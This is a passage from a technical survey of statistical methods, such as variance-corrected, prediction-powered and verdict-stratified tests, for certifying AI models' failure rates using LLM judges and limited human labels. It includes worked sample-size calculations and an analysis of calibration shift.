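A judge that is right 90% of the time (q = 90%) helps only when the failure rate is between 17% and 83%, so it is no help with a 5% threshold. For the range to reach down to 5%, q must be at least 95.8%, and for 1% it must be at least 99.0%. Below about 85%, the judge doesn't help at any failure rate. Lee and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, but it is uninformative about rare failures unless the sample is large. At 95% confidence, it needs more than 737 labels for a failure rate of 5% and more than 18,000 for 1%.

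They then checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on human votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation at any win rate, although the stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge that helps on one task may not help on another, and detecting failures is a different task from either benchmark, since both ask which of two answers people prefer.

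### What the experiments showed about power

Feng and colleagues measured false and missed certifications in the same experiments. On the synthetic data, where α was 25%, missed certifications became rarer as the judge's TPR rose or its FPR fell. The judge-based test beat the human-only test only when the judge had both a high TPR and a low FPR. With TPR fixed at 95%, the judge-based test did much better than the human-only test at an FPR of 5%, but no better and sometimes worse at an FPR of 50%.

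The crossover for a borderline model in that series is at an FPR of about 17% by Theorem 5.4. At α = 5%, the same calculation gives 4%. The synthetic experiments therefore make judges look more useful than they would be at typical safety thresholds.

The results on real data depended on both the judge and the model under test:

- **Jigsaw and Hate Speech.** The classifiers were Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the judges were LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The judge-based test did considerably better than the human-only test when the judge was more capable or the classifier less so, as the theorem predicts.
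- **SafeRLHF.** With the same four judges, the judge-based test again missed far fewer certifications when the judge was reliable.

The judge-based test did not outperform the known-rates test in any of these experiments. Prediction-powered tests, which combine the same labels differently, usually had more power than the variance-corrected test.

With very few labels, luck can matter more than the choice of test. In two of the four single runs on Hate Speech, the threshold was 60%, well above the classifier's 41% error rate, so the right decision was to certify. In one run, the labelled sample happened to contain 24% errors, and the human-only test certified the classifier while the judge-based test did not. In the other, the sample contained 48% errors, and only the judge-based test certified it.

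### Two ways to draw the calibration sample

An evaluator can have people label random outputs of the model under test, as Feng and colleagues assume. The calibration sample then comes from the population the safety claim covers, and its failures are ones this model produces. The evaluator can also use the same labels for a human-only test, provided they decide beforehand which test will count. But failures are rare, so finding 60 of them takes about 2,000 labels if the model fails 3% of the time and 6,000 if it fails 1% of the time.

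The alternative is to collect failures and acceptable outputs separately, for example by taking failures from earlier versions of the model or from prompts written to provoke them. Lee and colleagues state that this requires the judge to flag outputs with the same human label with the same probability in the calibration sample and the judged sample, though the share of failures may differ. In their simulation, the judged sample's true accuracy was 50% and the calibration sample's ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across that range because TPR and FPR do not depend on how common failures are.

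Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two samples. Failures that people collect because they are easy to recognize may also be easy for the judge to detect, which would inflate the TPR estimate and make false certification more likely.

Separate collection also complicates the comparison with the human-only test, which can't use a sample with extra failures to estimate how often the model fails. For a fair comparison, the human-only test should get as many random outputs as people could have labelled with the effort spent on the calibration sample. If labelling random outputs is the only way to find failures, that labelling counts towards the effort too.

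### How to divide the labels

If the evaluator can choose n1 and n0, some splits are better than others. Let

a = α·√(TPR(1 − TPR)) and b = (1 − α)·√(FPR(1 − FPR)).

The calibration variance is then a²/n1 + b²/n0. Moving one label from the acceptable outputs to the failures lowers the first term by about a²/n1² and raises the second by about b²/n0². At the best split these changes are equal, so

n1/n0 = a/b,

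and the variance is (a + b)²/n, where n is the total number of labels.

In the running example, a is 1.5 percentage points and b is 13.3, so about 10% of the 560 labels, or 57, should be failures, which is close to the 60 in the example. Compared with this split, an equal split would raise the calibration variance by 64%. A random sample would raise it by only 6% if it came from a borderline model, with about 28 failures, but by 84% if it came from a model that fails 1% of the time.

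If a failure costs k times as much to find and label as an acceptable output, the best ratio n1/n0 is smaller by a factor of √k. At nine times the cost, the evaluator should collect a third as many failures for each acceptable output. However, a calibration sample with few failures can make the judge look perfect, which is a reason to collect more failures than the variance formula gives.

The best split depends on TPR and FPR, which the evaluator doesn't know yet. Lee and colleagues propose the following adaptive procedure, described in the terms used here.

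1. People label a pilot sample, for example ten failures and ten acceptable outputs, and the judge grades it.
2. The evaluator estimates TPR and FPR from the pilot, after adding one flagged and one unflagged output to each group.
3. The evaluator sets n1/n0 to [flag rate/(1 − flag rate)]·√((1 − TPR)/FPR), using the flag rate in the judged sample.
4. People label the remaining outputs in that proportion, with each group at least as large as in the pilot.

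The third step approximates a/b for an accurate judge, with the flag rate in place of the failure rate. In the running example, suppose the judge flags nine of the ten pilot failures and none of the ten acceptable outputs. With a flag rate of 5.6%, the rule gives 43 failures among 560 labels instead of 57. Using 43 instead of 57 raises the calibration variance by less than 1%, so the split works well even when the pilot estimates are far off.

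In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 200 calibration labels and 1,000 judged outputs, the adaptive split gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split. They also cite a case in which about 200 equally divided labels make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The numbers in that case imply that every output is a failure, so it is a poor guide to certification. The claimed width also doesn't match their own formula, which gives 13 points for the equal split and 11 for the adaptive split.

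For a hypothesis test, the evaluator should use α/(1 − α) in the third step instead of the observed flag rate, so that the design is complete before the judge grades the model. The evaluator should also leave the pilot out of the final calibration sample. Otherwise n1 and n0 would depend on some of the judge's verdicts in that sample, which would violate an assumption of the exact test's guarantee.

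### A sample-size calculation

Suppose a developer expects a model to fail about 3% of the time and wants a 90% chance of certifying it at α = 5%. The judge has a TPR of about 90% and an FPR of about 2%, and it will grade 10,000 outputs.

1. **Find the permitted standard error.** The distance between the flag rates is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 percentage points. It has to cover 1.645 standard errors for the significance level and 1.282 for the power, so the standard error can be at most 1.76/2.926 = 0.60 points.
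2. **Subtract the judged sample's part.** Its standard error is 0.245 points. Since variances add, the calibration sample may contribute √(0.601² − 0.245²) = 0.549 points.
3. **Compute the number of labels.** With the best split, n = (a + b)²/0.549², where a + b is 14.8 points. That gives about 727 labels, of which 74 are failures and 653 are acceptable outputs.

Putting these numbers back into the power formula gives a power of 90.5%. The calculation below repeats the steps for other judges and a stricter threshold. It assumes a TPR of 90% throughout, with 10,000 judged outputs at α = 5% and 100,000 at α = 1%.

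| Threshold and failure rate | FPR | Labels, collected separately | Labels, random sample | Labels, human-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | 2% | 727 | 853 | 833 |
| 5% and 3% | 0.5% | 207 | 372 | 833 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 2% | about 10,100 | about 10,700 | 2,582 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.1% | 521 | about 1,230 | 2,582 |

In the first row, the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 13% if the evaluator has a ready supply of failures, but not at all if the calibration sample is random. This judge easily meets the rule for borderline models, but the model being tested is safer than borderline. With an FPR of 0.5%, the judge reduces the number of labels by more than half under either design. At a 1% threshold, a judge with an FPR of 2% quadruples the number of labels needed.

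The judge may help most when testing later versions of the model. The human-only test needs 833 new labels for each version, while the calibration sample can be reused as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

The smaller numbers in the table are optimistic. A random sample of 1,230 outputs from a model that fails 0.5% of the time contains about six failures, too few for a reliable variance estimate. In the second row, about 43% of calibration samples with 169 acceptable outputs would contain no false alarms. An evaluator should plan with pessimistic guesses for TPR and FPR and then simulate the whole design.

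A stronger guarantee also takes more labels. By a rough calculation, the exact test with three bounds would need about 2,300 labels for the first row, or 1,300 if the judge graded 100,000 outputs. With this judge, an evaluator who insists on an exact guarantee and can't review the flagged outputs would do better with the human-only test.

### Using prior knowledge about the judge

With few labels, an evaluator can restrict the estimates of TPR and FPR to a plausible range, as mentioned earlier, by moving any estimate outside the range to the nearest limit. The evaluator then estimates the variances by simulation.

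Feng and colleagues tested loose bounds (TPR at least 50% and FPR at most 50%) and tight bounds (each rate within a relative 1%, 2.5% or 5% of its true value). They report that the bounds consistently reduced missed certifications, most of all with fewer than 50 labels.

The tight ranges require knowledge that evaluators rarely have. For a judge with an FPR of 2%, the widest of these ranges runs from 1.9% to 2.1%. Measuring FPR that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 75,000 human-labelled acceptable outputs. The loose ranges are realistic, but with a good judge they rarely change anything. If TPR is 90%, an estimate of it from only five failures falls below 50% less than 1% of the time.

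The test keeps its approximate control of false certification if the ranges contain the true rates, but can lose that control entirely otherwise. In the earlier example, an evaluator assumes that TPR is at least 80% when it is really 60%. The evaluator then raises nearly every TPR estimate based on 60 failures to 80%. Because these raised estimates hardly vary from sample to sample, their simulated variance is close to zero, and a borderline model passes about 45% of the time.

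More human labels would not correct the mistake, because the evaluator would keep overriding them. The potential benefit is also small, since knowing TPR exactly would raise the power for a model that fails 3% of the time only from 84% to 87%. Knowing FPR would help far more. Feng and colleagues recommend bounds only to evaluators who are highly confident in them.

### Label budgets for panels of judges

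Some evaluators use several judges in the hope that their errors cancel out. The test needs a single verdict for each output, and learning how to combine the judges also takes human labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, studied how to divide a limited number of labels among ranking the judges, fitting the rule that combines them, and checking which candidate rule works best. They suggest a default ratio of 1:2:1.

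They compared simple rules, such as averages and weighted votes, with a table with a separate entry for every pattern of verdicts. The table can represent any interaction between the judges, but it needs enough labels to fill its entries. With seven judges, four datasets and 20 to 800 labels for fitting, the simple rules had the lower mean squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons. The difference was statistically clear in 11. Once there were enough labels to cover every pattern, the table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on six judges jointly.

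The table is even less suitable for certification when failures are rare. Seven yes-or-no verdicts can form 128 patterns, so the 74 failures in the worked calculation would leave at least 54 patterns without a failure. A simple majority vote fixed in advance uses no labels for fitting, and the evaluator has to estimate only one TPR and one FPR.

An evaluator who does fit a rule needs a separate calibration sample afterwards, because the rule will look more accurate than it is on the labels used to fit or select it. In the first row of the table above, the judge saves at most 106 labels over the human-only test, so a panel that uses more than that for ranking, fitting and checking is worthwhile only if it improves the judge's error rates. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with one strong judge or a simple average and adding complexity only when separate validation labels show a gain.

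## Using the human labels differently: prediction-powered and verdict-stratified tests

The variance-corrected test uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But when people label a random sample of the model's outputs, the share of failures among them is also a direct estimate of the failure rate, which the test doesn't use. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that direct estimate and uses the judge to make it more precise.

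### Adjusting the human estimate

Suppose people label m = 500 random outputs and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of these failures and 10 of the 480 acceptable outputs. It also flags 460 of 10,000 other outputs from the same model. With α = 5%, Feng and colleagues' algorithm for the prediction-powered test runs as follows.

1. **Take the human failure rate.** Here r = 20/500 = 4.0%.
2. **Compare the judge's flag rates on the two samples.** The judge flagged f = 28/500 = 5.6% of the human-labelled outputs but only F = 4.6% of the judged sample. The human-labelled sample therefore probably contains more failures than usual.
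3. **Adjust the estimate.** The adjusted failure rate is r + λ(F − f), where the weight λ determines how strongly the evaluator relies on the judge.
4. **Compute the standard error.** Its square is r(1 − r)/m + λ²A − 2λB. A is the variance of the difference between the flag rates, F(1 − F)/n_J + f(1 − f)/m. B is the covariance between the human failure rate and the flag rate on the same outputs, (b − r·f)/m, where b is the share of outputs that are failures and that the judge flagged (18/500).
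5. **Decide.** The evaluator certifies the model if the adjusted rate is below α − 1.645 standard errors.

For any fixed λ, the adjustment is zero on average, because both samples come from the same population and so have the same expected flag rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased however often the judge errs, and the evaluator does not need to estimate TPR or FPR.

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, uses λ = B/A, which minimizes the estimated variance. Ridge PPI uses λ = B/(A + τ), where the penalty τ pulls λ towards zero to make it less sensitive to noise. Feng and colleagues choose τ by splitting the human labels in half, fitting λ on one half and checking its predictions on the other, then swapping the halves.

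| Method | λ | Estimated failure rate | Standard error | Certify below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 4.0% | 0.88 points | 3.56% |
| PPI | 1 | 3.0% | 0.72 points | 3.82% |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 3.4% | 0.59 points | 4.02% |

Both prediction-powered tests certify this model, while the human labels alone do not.

### Why PPI++ needs fewer labels

With unlimited judged outputs and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

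R(1 − R)/m × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. In terms of the judge's error rates, ρ² = R(1 − R)(TPR − FPR)² / (R_J(1 − R_J)). For a borderline model at α = 5% and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the flag rate is 9.25% and ρ² is 0.41. PPI++ then has 0.59 times the variance of the human-only estimate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the same labels has 1.45 times that variance.

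A random calibration sample provides two nearly independent estimates of R: the share of failures in it, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent to averaging the two with the weights that minimize variance, so the reciprocal of its variance is the sum of the reciprocals of theirs. For the figures above, 1/0.59 = 1 + 1/1.45. Its variance therefore can't be higher than that of either estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

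The following calculation gives the variance for several judges as a multiple of the human-only variance, again for a borderline model at 5%.

| TPR | FPR | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 5% | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 20% | 13.7 | 3.7 | 0.93 |

PPI with λ fixed at 1 can be worse than using no judge, because it gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one.

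The difference changes the sample plans worked out earlier for the variance-corrected test. The next table shows how many human labels are needed for 90% power when the TPR is 90%, with 10,000 judged outputs at α = 5% and 100,000 at α = 1%. The PPI++ figures use a margin as large as a borderline model would require.

| Threshold and failure rate | FPR | Human-only | Variance-corrected, random sample | Variance-corrected, collected separately | PPI++ |
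|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | 2% | 833 | 853 | 727 | about 370 |
| 5% and 3% | 0.5% | 833 | 372 | 207 | about 190 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 2% | 2,582 | about 10,700 | about 10,100 | about 1,990 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.1% | 2,582 | about 1,230 | 521 | about 570 |

In the third row, the judge is too inaccurate for the variance-corrected test, but it still saves about a fifth of the human labels under PPI++. In the last row, the variance-corrected test does slightly better if the evaluator already has a supply of failures. PPI++ can't use failures collected separately, because it starts from the failure rate in a random sample.

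### The efficient estimator

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* examines whether any other method could do better. It uses the efficient influence function, which gives the lowest variance a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. The resulting estimator is simple when the human and judge labels are both yes or no. The evaluator groups the human-labelled outputs by the judge's verdict, finds the failure rate in each group, and averages the two rates, weighting each by its group's share of all outputs in both samples.

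In the example, 18 of the 28 flagged outputs (64.3%) and 2 of the 472 unflagged ones (0.42%) were failures. The judge flagged 4.65% of all 10,500 outputs. The estimated failure rate is 4.65% × 64.3% + 95.35% × 0.42% = 3.4%, the same as with PPI++.

The paper proves that this estimator, the maximum-likelihood estimate and PPI++ with the best λ all reach the minimum variance in large samples. Plain PPI has a higher variance unless the judge is perfect, and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still. The proof assumes a random calibration sample.

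This partly answers a question that Feng and colleagues leave open. They found that prediction-powered tests have less power than the known-rates test, and they suggest that modelling the judge might reduce the difference. With a random sample and yes-or-no labels, modelling the judge can't improve on PPI++ in large samples unless it uses new information, such as reliable limits on TPR or features of the prompts.

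The efficiency paper simulated a judge that gives one of three scores instead of a verdict, along with a continuous human rating. When the average human rating did not rise in equal steps with the judge's score, PPI++ still gave valid intervals, but estimating the average rating separately for each score gave shorter ones. An evaluator whose judge scores harmfulness from 1 to 5 could likewise estimate a failure rate for each score, if each score has enough human labels.

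### What the comparisons found

In the simulations described earlier, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found that PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain PPI did. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

The paper also used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and the paper drew a random tenth of them as the calibration sample, repeating the draw 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, with coverage close to 90%. Plain PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, compared with the 76 to 96 points noted earlier for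 Rogan–Gladen.

The paper does not compare these widths with an interval from the human votes alone. A normal approximation using only the 41 to 49 calibration votes gives a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide. So PPI++ limited the damage from weak judges in this experiment, but using the judges doesn't appear to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered tests usually had more power than the variance-corrected test. On the online comments, they did better especially with poor judges. On the synthetic data, some variants had no advantage when the judge had a high TPR and a low FPR, and the variance formulas also predict a small difference in that case. For a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and a model whose failure rate equals that experiment's threshold of 25%, the variance is 0.31 times the human-only variance with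 Rogan–Gladen, 0.26 times with PPI and 0.24 times with PPI++.

### False certification with few labelled failures

Feng and colleagues call it "trivial to show" that the prediction-powered tests keep false certification below ζ, but give no proof. The claim holds approximately in large samples. In small samples, these tests have the same weakness as the variance-corrected test, because they estimate their standard error from a few rare outcomes.

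The test goes wrong most simply when people find no failures in the labeled sample. Then r, b and B are all zero, and PPI++ sets λ to zero. The estimated failure rate is 0% with a standard error of 0, so the test certifies the model at any threshold. With 50 labels, a model that fails 5% of the time produces such a sample 7.7% of the time, so this case alone exceeds the permitted 5% rate of false certification. Ridge PPI doesn't help, since its λ is also zero.

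Other samples add to the risk. For a judge with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 2% and unlimited judged outputs, the probabilities of all the samples that pass add up to a false certification rate of about 12% with 50 labels, 9% with 100 and 7% with 200.

A judge without false alarms is more dangerous. If its TPR is 90%, a random sample of 100 human-labeled outputs from a borderline model contains no missed failure 61% of the time. The judge then agrees with people on every labeled output, and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the judge's flag rate, which is 4.5% instead of the true 5%. With 10,000 judged outputs, the estimated standard error is only about 0.2 points, and the test certifies the model about 47% of the time overall. Even with 500 labels, about 25 of them failures, it certifies the model about 11% of the time. The test's reliability here depends on the number of failures that people found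 and the judge missed, which is very small when the judge is good.

The published simulations would not reveal this problem, because none of them tests a borderline model with rare failures. An evaluator who wants to use PPI++ for rare failures should simulate the planned test over a grid of judges, as with the variance-corrected test, and include judges with an FPR of zero.

Plain PPI also has an exact version. The failure rate equals the flag rate, minus the share of all outputs that are false alarms, plus the share that are missed failures. The evaluator can compute Clopper–Pearson bounds for these three quantities, upper for the flag rate and missed failures and lower for the false alarms, dividing ζ among them. In the example with 500 labels, using error levels of 0.01 for the flag rate and 0.02 for each of the others gives an upper bound of 5.1% − 0.9% + 1.5% = 5.7%, so this test does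 not certify the model that PPI++ passed. Csillag and colleagues (2025) developed a prediction-powered method based on e-values, which suits evaluators who check results repeatedly.

### Choosing which outputs people label

PPI++ uses human labels on randomly chosen outputs, most of which both the judge and people find acceptable. The evaluator can instead use stratified sampling, with the judge's verdict defining the strata. The evaluator runs the judge first, then decides how many flagged and unflagged outputs to send to people, choosing at random within each group. Like the efficient estimator, the estimate weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the judged sample and adds the results.

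The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its share of outputs multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. For a model whose failure rate is right at a 5% threshold and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, about 41% of the labels should go to flagged outputs, which make up only 9% of the total. With unlimited judged outputs, the variance of the estimate is then 0.27 times that of the human-only estimate, compared with 0.59 times for PPI++. If the FPR is 2%, the ratios are 0.20 and 0.39.

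The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates in the two groups beforehand, but can guess them from an earlier version of the model. As with a review of flagged outputs, people should see both groups mixed together without the judge's verdicts.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs. Suppose α is 1%, the model fails 0.5% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%. Out of 50,000 outputs, the judge flags about 474, of which about 225 are failures, and misses about 25 failures among the remaining 49,526. People can check every flagged output but only a small part of the rest. If they label 1,400 unflagged outputs, each one represents about 35, so a single failure among them raises the estimate about as much as 35 confirmed failures among the flagged outputs.

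The labellers may also find no failures in the unflagged sample, and then the usual standard error for that group is zero. This is most dangerous when the judge misses many failures. Suppose the judge's TPR is 60%, and people check every flagged output but only 200 unflagged ones. If the model is borderline, with a true failure rate of 1%, those 200 contain no failures about 44% of the time. The estimated failure rate is then about 0.6% with almost no apparent uncertainty, and the model passes a normal-approximation test.

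### An exact test for the two groups

Binomial bounds remove this danger. Every failure is either flagged or unflagged, so the failure rate is the probability of a flagged failure plus the probability of an unflagged one. The latter can't exceed the failure rate among unflagged outputs. With ζ = 0.05, the test is:

1. People check every flagged output in the judged sample. The evaluator computes an upper Clopper–Pearson bound for the share of the whole sample that they confirm as failures, at an error level of 0.01.
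2. People label a random sample of unflagged outputs. The evaluator computes an upper bound for the failure rate in that group, at an error level of 0.04.
3. The evaluator certifies the model if the two bounds add up to less than α.

A false certification requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has probability at most 0.05 at any sample size.

In the example, suppose people confirm 225 failures among the flagged outputs and find one among the 1,400 unflagged ones. The upper bounds are 0.52% for the flagged group and 0.36% for the unflagged group, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.88% and the model passes at 1%. The estimated failure rate is 0.52%, and the unflagged group accounts for about four fifths of the gap between this estimate and the 0.88% bound. The model would still just pass with two unflagged failures, but not with three.

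A model that fails 0.5% of the time passes this test about 90% of the time. The test uses about 1,900 human labels, compared with 2,582 for the human-only test in the earlier table. PPI++ uses only about 1,260 with the same judge and judged sample, but its guarantee, unlike this test's, depends on a normal approximation.

At higher thresholds, the exact test may not save any labels. For α = 5%, a failure rate of 3% and the judge from the running example, it needs roughly 890 labels with 10,000 judged outputs, about as many as the human-only test. More than half of those labels are used to check flags. The exact test that bounds TPR and FPR still needs far more, at 2,300 labels.

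If checking every flagged output would take too long, people can label a random sample of those as well. The evaluator needs three upper bounds: F_up for the flag rate, p1 for the failure rate among flagged outputs, and p0 for the failure rate among unflagged ones. If p1 is larger than p0, the overall failure rate is at most F_up·p1 + (1 − F_up)·p0. The error levels of the three bounds must add up to ζ.

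The guarantee holds for any judge, including one whose errors depend on the topic or style of an output, although a poor judge makes the test less powerful. The guarantee requires independent outputs, random selection within each group, and human labels taken as the truth.

### What estimating TPR and FPR still offers

Feng and colleagues argue that their test makes up for its lower power by being easier to interpret, because TPR and FPR show how often the judge makes each kind of error and help an evaluator choose a better judge. That is a good reason to report the two rates, but an evaluator can estimate them from the same random sample and still use PPI++ for the decision.

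A stronger argument for the variance-corrected test is that it can reuse its calibration sample for later versions of the model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that PPI++ needs human labels on the outputs of the model being evaluated. In the first row of the label table, PPI++ needs about 370 new labels for each version of the model. The variance-corrected test needs 853 once, so it uses fewer labels in total from the third version onwards, provided the judge's error rates are stable across versions.

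PPI++ also works better with weak judges, according to Fiedler, but he warns that it doesn't fix them. When a judge barely distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs, he advises treating every estimate more cautiously rather than switching methods. For certification, PPI++ with a weak judge is little more than a human-only test with a less reliable standard error, so an exact human-only test is the simpler choice.

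### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller.

The variance formula shows why, if the model's accuracy means its share of acceptable outputs. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. This implies (1 − R)·FPR ≥ R·TPR, so at least half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Even if the judge catches every failure, the remaining variance is at least 1/(2(1 − R)) of the human-only variance, or 0.53 at a failure rate of 5%.

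The judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% falls just below this limit. It is right on 94.75% of a borderline model's outputs, 95% of which are acceptable, and PPI++ leaves 59% of the variance. With an FPR of 2%, the judge is right on 97.6% of outputs and PPI++ can save more than half of the labels. The requirement becomes stricter as models improve. For a model that fails 0.5% of the time, the judge has to be right on more than 99.5% of outputs before PPI++ can save more than half of the labels.

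This derivation assumes that people label a random sample. Verdict-stratified labelling reduces the variance to 0.27 for the judge with an FPR of 5%, so choosing which outputs to label can save more labels than the limit allows. But these large savings are calculated with the normal approximation, and only part of them remains under the exact test.

An evaluator with several judges could also try to improve the verdicts before using any of these tests. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares two ways to use a fixed number of human labels. One calibrates the combined output of all the judges, and the other ranks the judges by accuracy and keeps only the best. Calibrating the full panel was usually better, because even a less accurate judge can add information. However, the paper measures how well the predicted probabilities match the human labels, and a method that does better on that measure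 may still detect few of the rare failures that every judge misses.

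## When the calibration data do not represent the outputs being tested

Every test that uses a judge's estimated error rates applies rates measured on labelled outputs to unlabelled ones. If the labelled outputs come from an older model, or from prompts written to provoke failures, the evaluator has to assume that the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs. The test's margin covers chance variation in the samples but not a difference between the populations they come from, so collecting more data from the same sources doesn't correct a wrong assumption.

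### What has to stay the same

Feng and colleagues assume that the calibration and test samples come from the same population, although the Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in both. Lee and colleagues compare several estimators and find that each requires a different quantity to be the same in both samples.

| Method | What must match in the two samples |
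|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Failure rate |
| Plain PPI | Difference between failure rate and flag rate |
| Failure rate estimated separately for each verdict | Share of failures among flagged outputs, and among unflagged ones |
| Rogan–Gladen and the variance-corrected test | TPR and FPR |

Only the variance-corrected test still works when the failure rate changes but the judge's error rates do not. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% on every model. An evaluator calibrates it on an old model that fails 2% of the time, then tests a new one that fails 5% of the time. Plain PPI would on average estimate the new failure rate at 4.6%, and PPI++ at 3.3%, because both start from the old model's 2% and add only part of the increase. PPI++ would need a weight of λ = 1/(TPR − FPR) to add the full increase, and Fiedler shows that this weight turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.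 PPI++ therefore keeps its advantage in precision only if the evaluator has labels from the tested model.

In Lee and colleagues' simulation of such a shift, all the estimators except Rogan–Gladen were biased. With an accuracy of 25% in the calibration sample and 50% in the judged sample, their settings imply an average estimate of 40% from plain PPI and 32% from the verdict-based method. But they gave the simulated judge the same error rates in both samples, so the experiment doesn't test whether real judges' error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and judging prompt for both samples.

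### Small changes can defeat the test

Suppose that in the running example the judge catches only 70% of the tested model's failures, instead of the 90% estimated from the calibration sample. A borderline model's flag rate is then 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.4%, one percentage point below the 6.4% calculated with the estimated 90%. This drop is nearly as large as the test's margin of 1.10 points, so the probability of false certification rises from 5% to about 44%, by the normal approximation.

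Now suppose that TPR stays at 90% but FPR on the tested model is 1% instead of 2%. The false certification rate rises to about 41%, even though the judge makes fewer errors. In 10,000 outputs from a borderline model, the evaluator expects 190 false alarms but the judge raises only 95, so the test in effect counts 95 correct flags as false alarms. (Exact binomial calculations give figures two or three percentage points lower in both cases.) With much larger samples, the margin would shrink and a borderline model would pass almost every time.

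The second change does not invalidate the simpler exact test that sets FPR to zero, because that test subtracts no false alarms from the flags. It still relies on the TPR estimate.

If FPR instead rises to 3%, a model that fails 3% of the time passes about 32% of the time instead of 84%.

Fiedler derives a formula for the resulting error when an evaluator uses one model's error rates to correct another's score. In terms of failures, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is off by

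[R·(change in TPR) + (1 − R)·(change in FPR)] / (TPR − FPR),

where the denominator uses the calibration sample's rates. Both changes above make a failure rate of 5% look like 3.9%. A small TPR − FPR makes either kind of change worse.

### Sharing calibration between models

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose accuracies differed by five percentage points, using calibration labels from one model to correct both scores. When the judge's TPR − FPR differed by 0.05 between the models, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference in accuracy too rarely, even with a moderately good judge. In other simulations, TPR − FPR was 0.3 for the first model and higher for the second. Once the two values differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw judge scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ intervals computed with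 labels from each model contained it close to 95% of the time.

He then tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key replaces human labels. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared version, he used only Qwen's calibration labels, as a developer might when comparing a new model with one whose outputs people have already labelled.

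On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, TPR − FPR was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

In Fiedler's table, the judge's error rates for the two models differ mainly in FPR, which was 25% for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. TPR differed less, at 35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen, although Fiedler's discussion emphasizes how seldom the judge recognized Gemma's wrong answers. Using Qwen's rates for Gemma therefore made Gemma look worse than it was, which is harmless for safety.

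Reversing the roles could lead an evaluator to certify an unsafe model. Suppose the evaluator calibrates on Gemma's outputs and then tests a model on which the judge behaves as it did with Qwen. At α = 5%, the converted threshold is 25.9%. A model that fails 30% of the time has a flag rate of 12.7%, so it passes easily, even after the evaluator subtracts a margin of about five points from the threshold. In this extreme case, the flag rate is below the estimated FPR, which would at least be a warning sign.

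Comparing TPR − FPR between models can also miss a problem. On mathematics, the interval for the difference in TPR − FPR included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were almost equal. On engineering, the difference in TPR − FPR was again not statistically clear, but the judge caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's. That gap in TPR was clear, and Gemma's lower FPR partly offset it. For certification, evaluators should compare TPR and FPR separately, because the test weights them very differently.

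### How much safety judges vary

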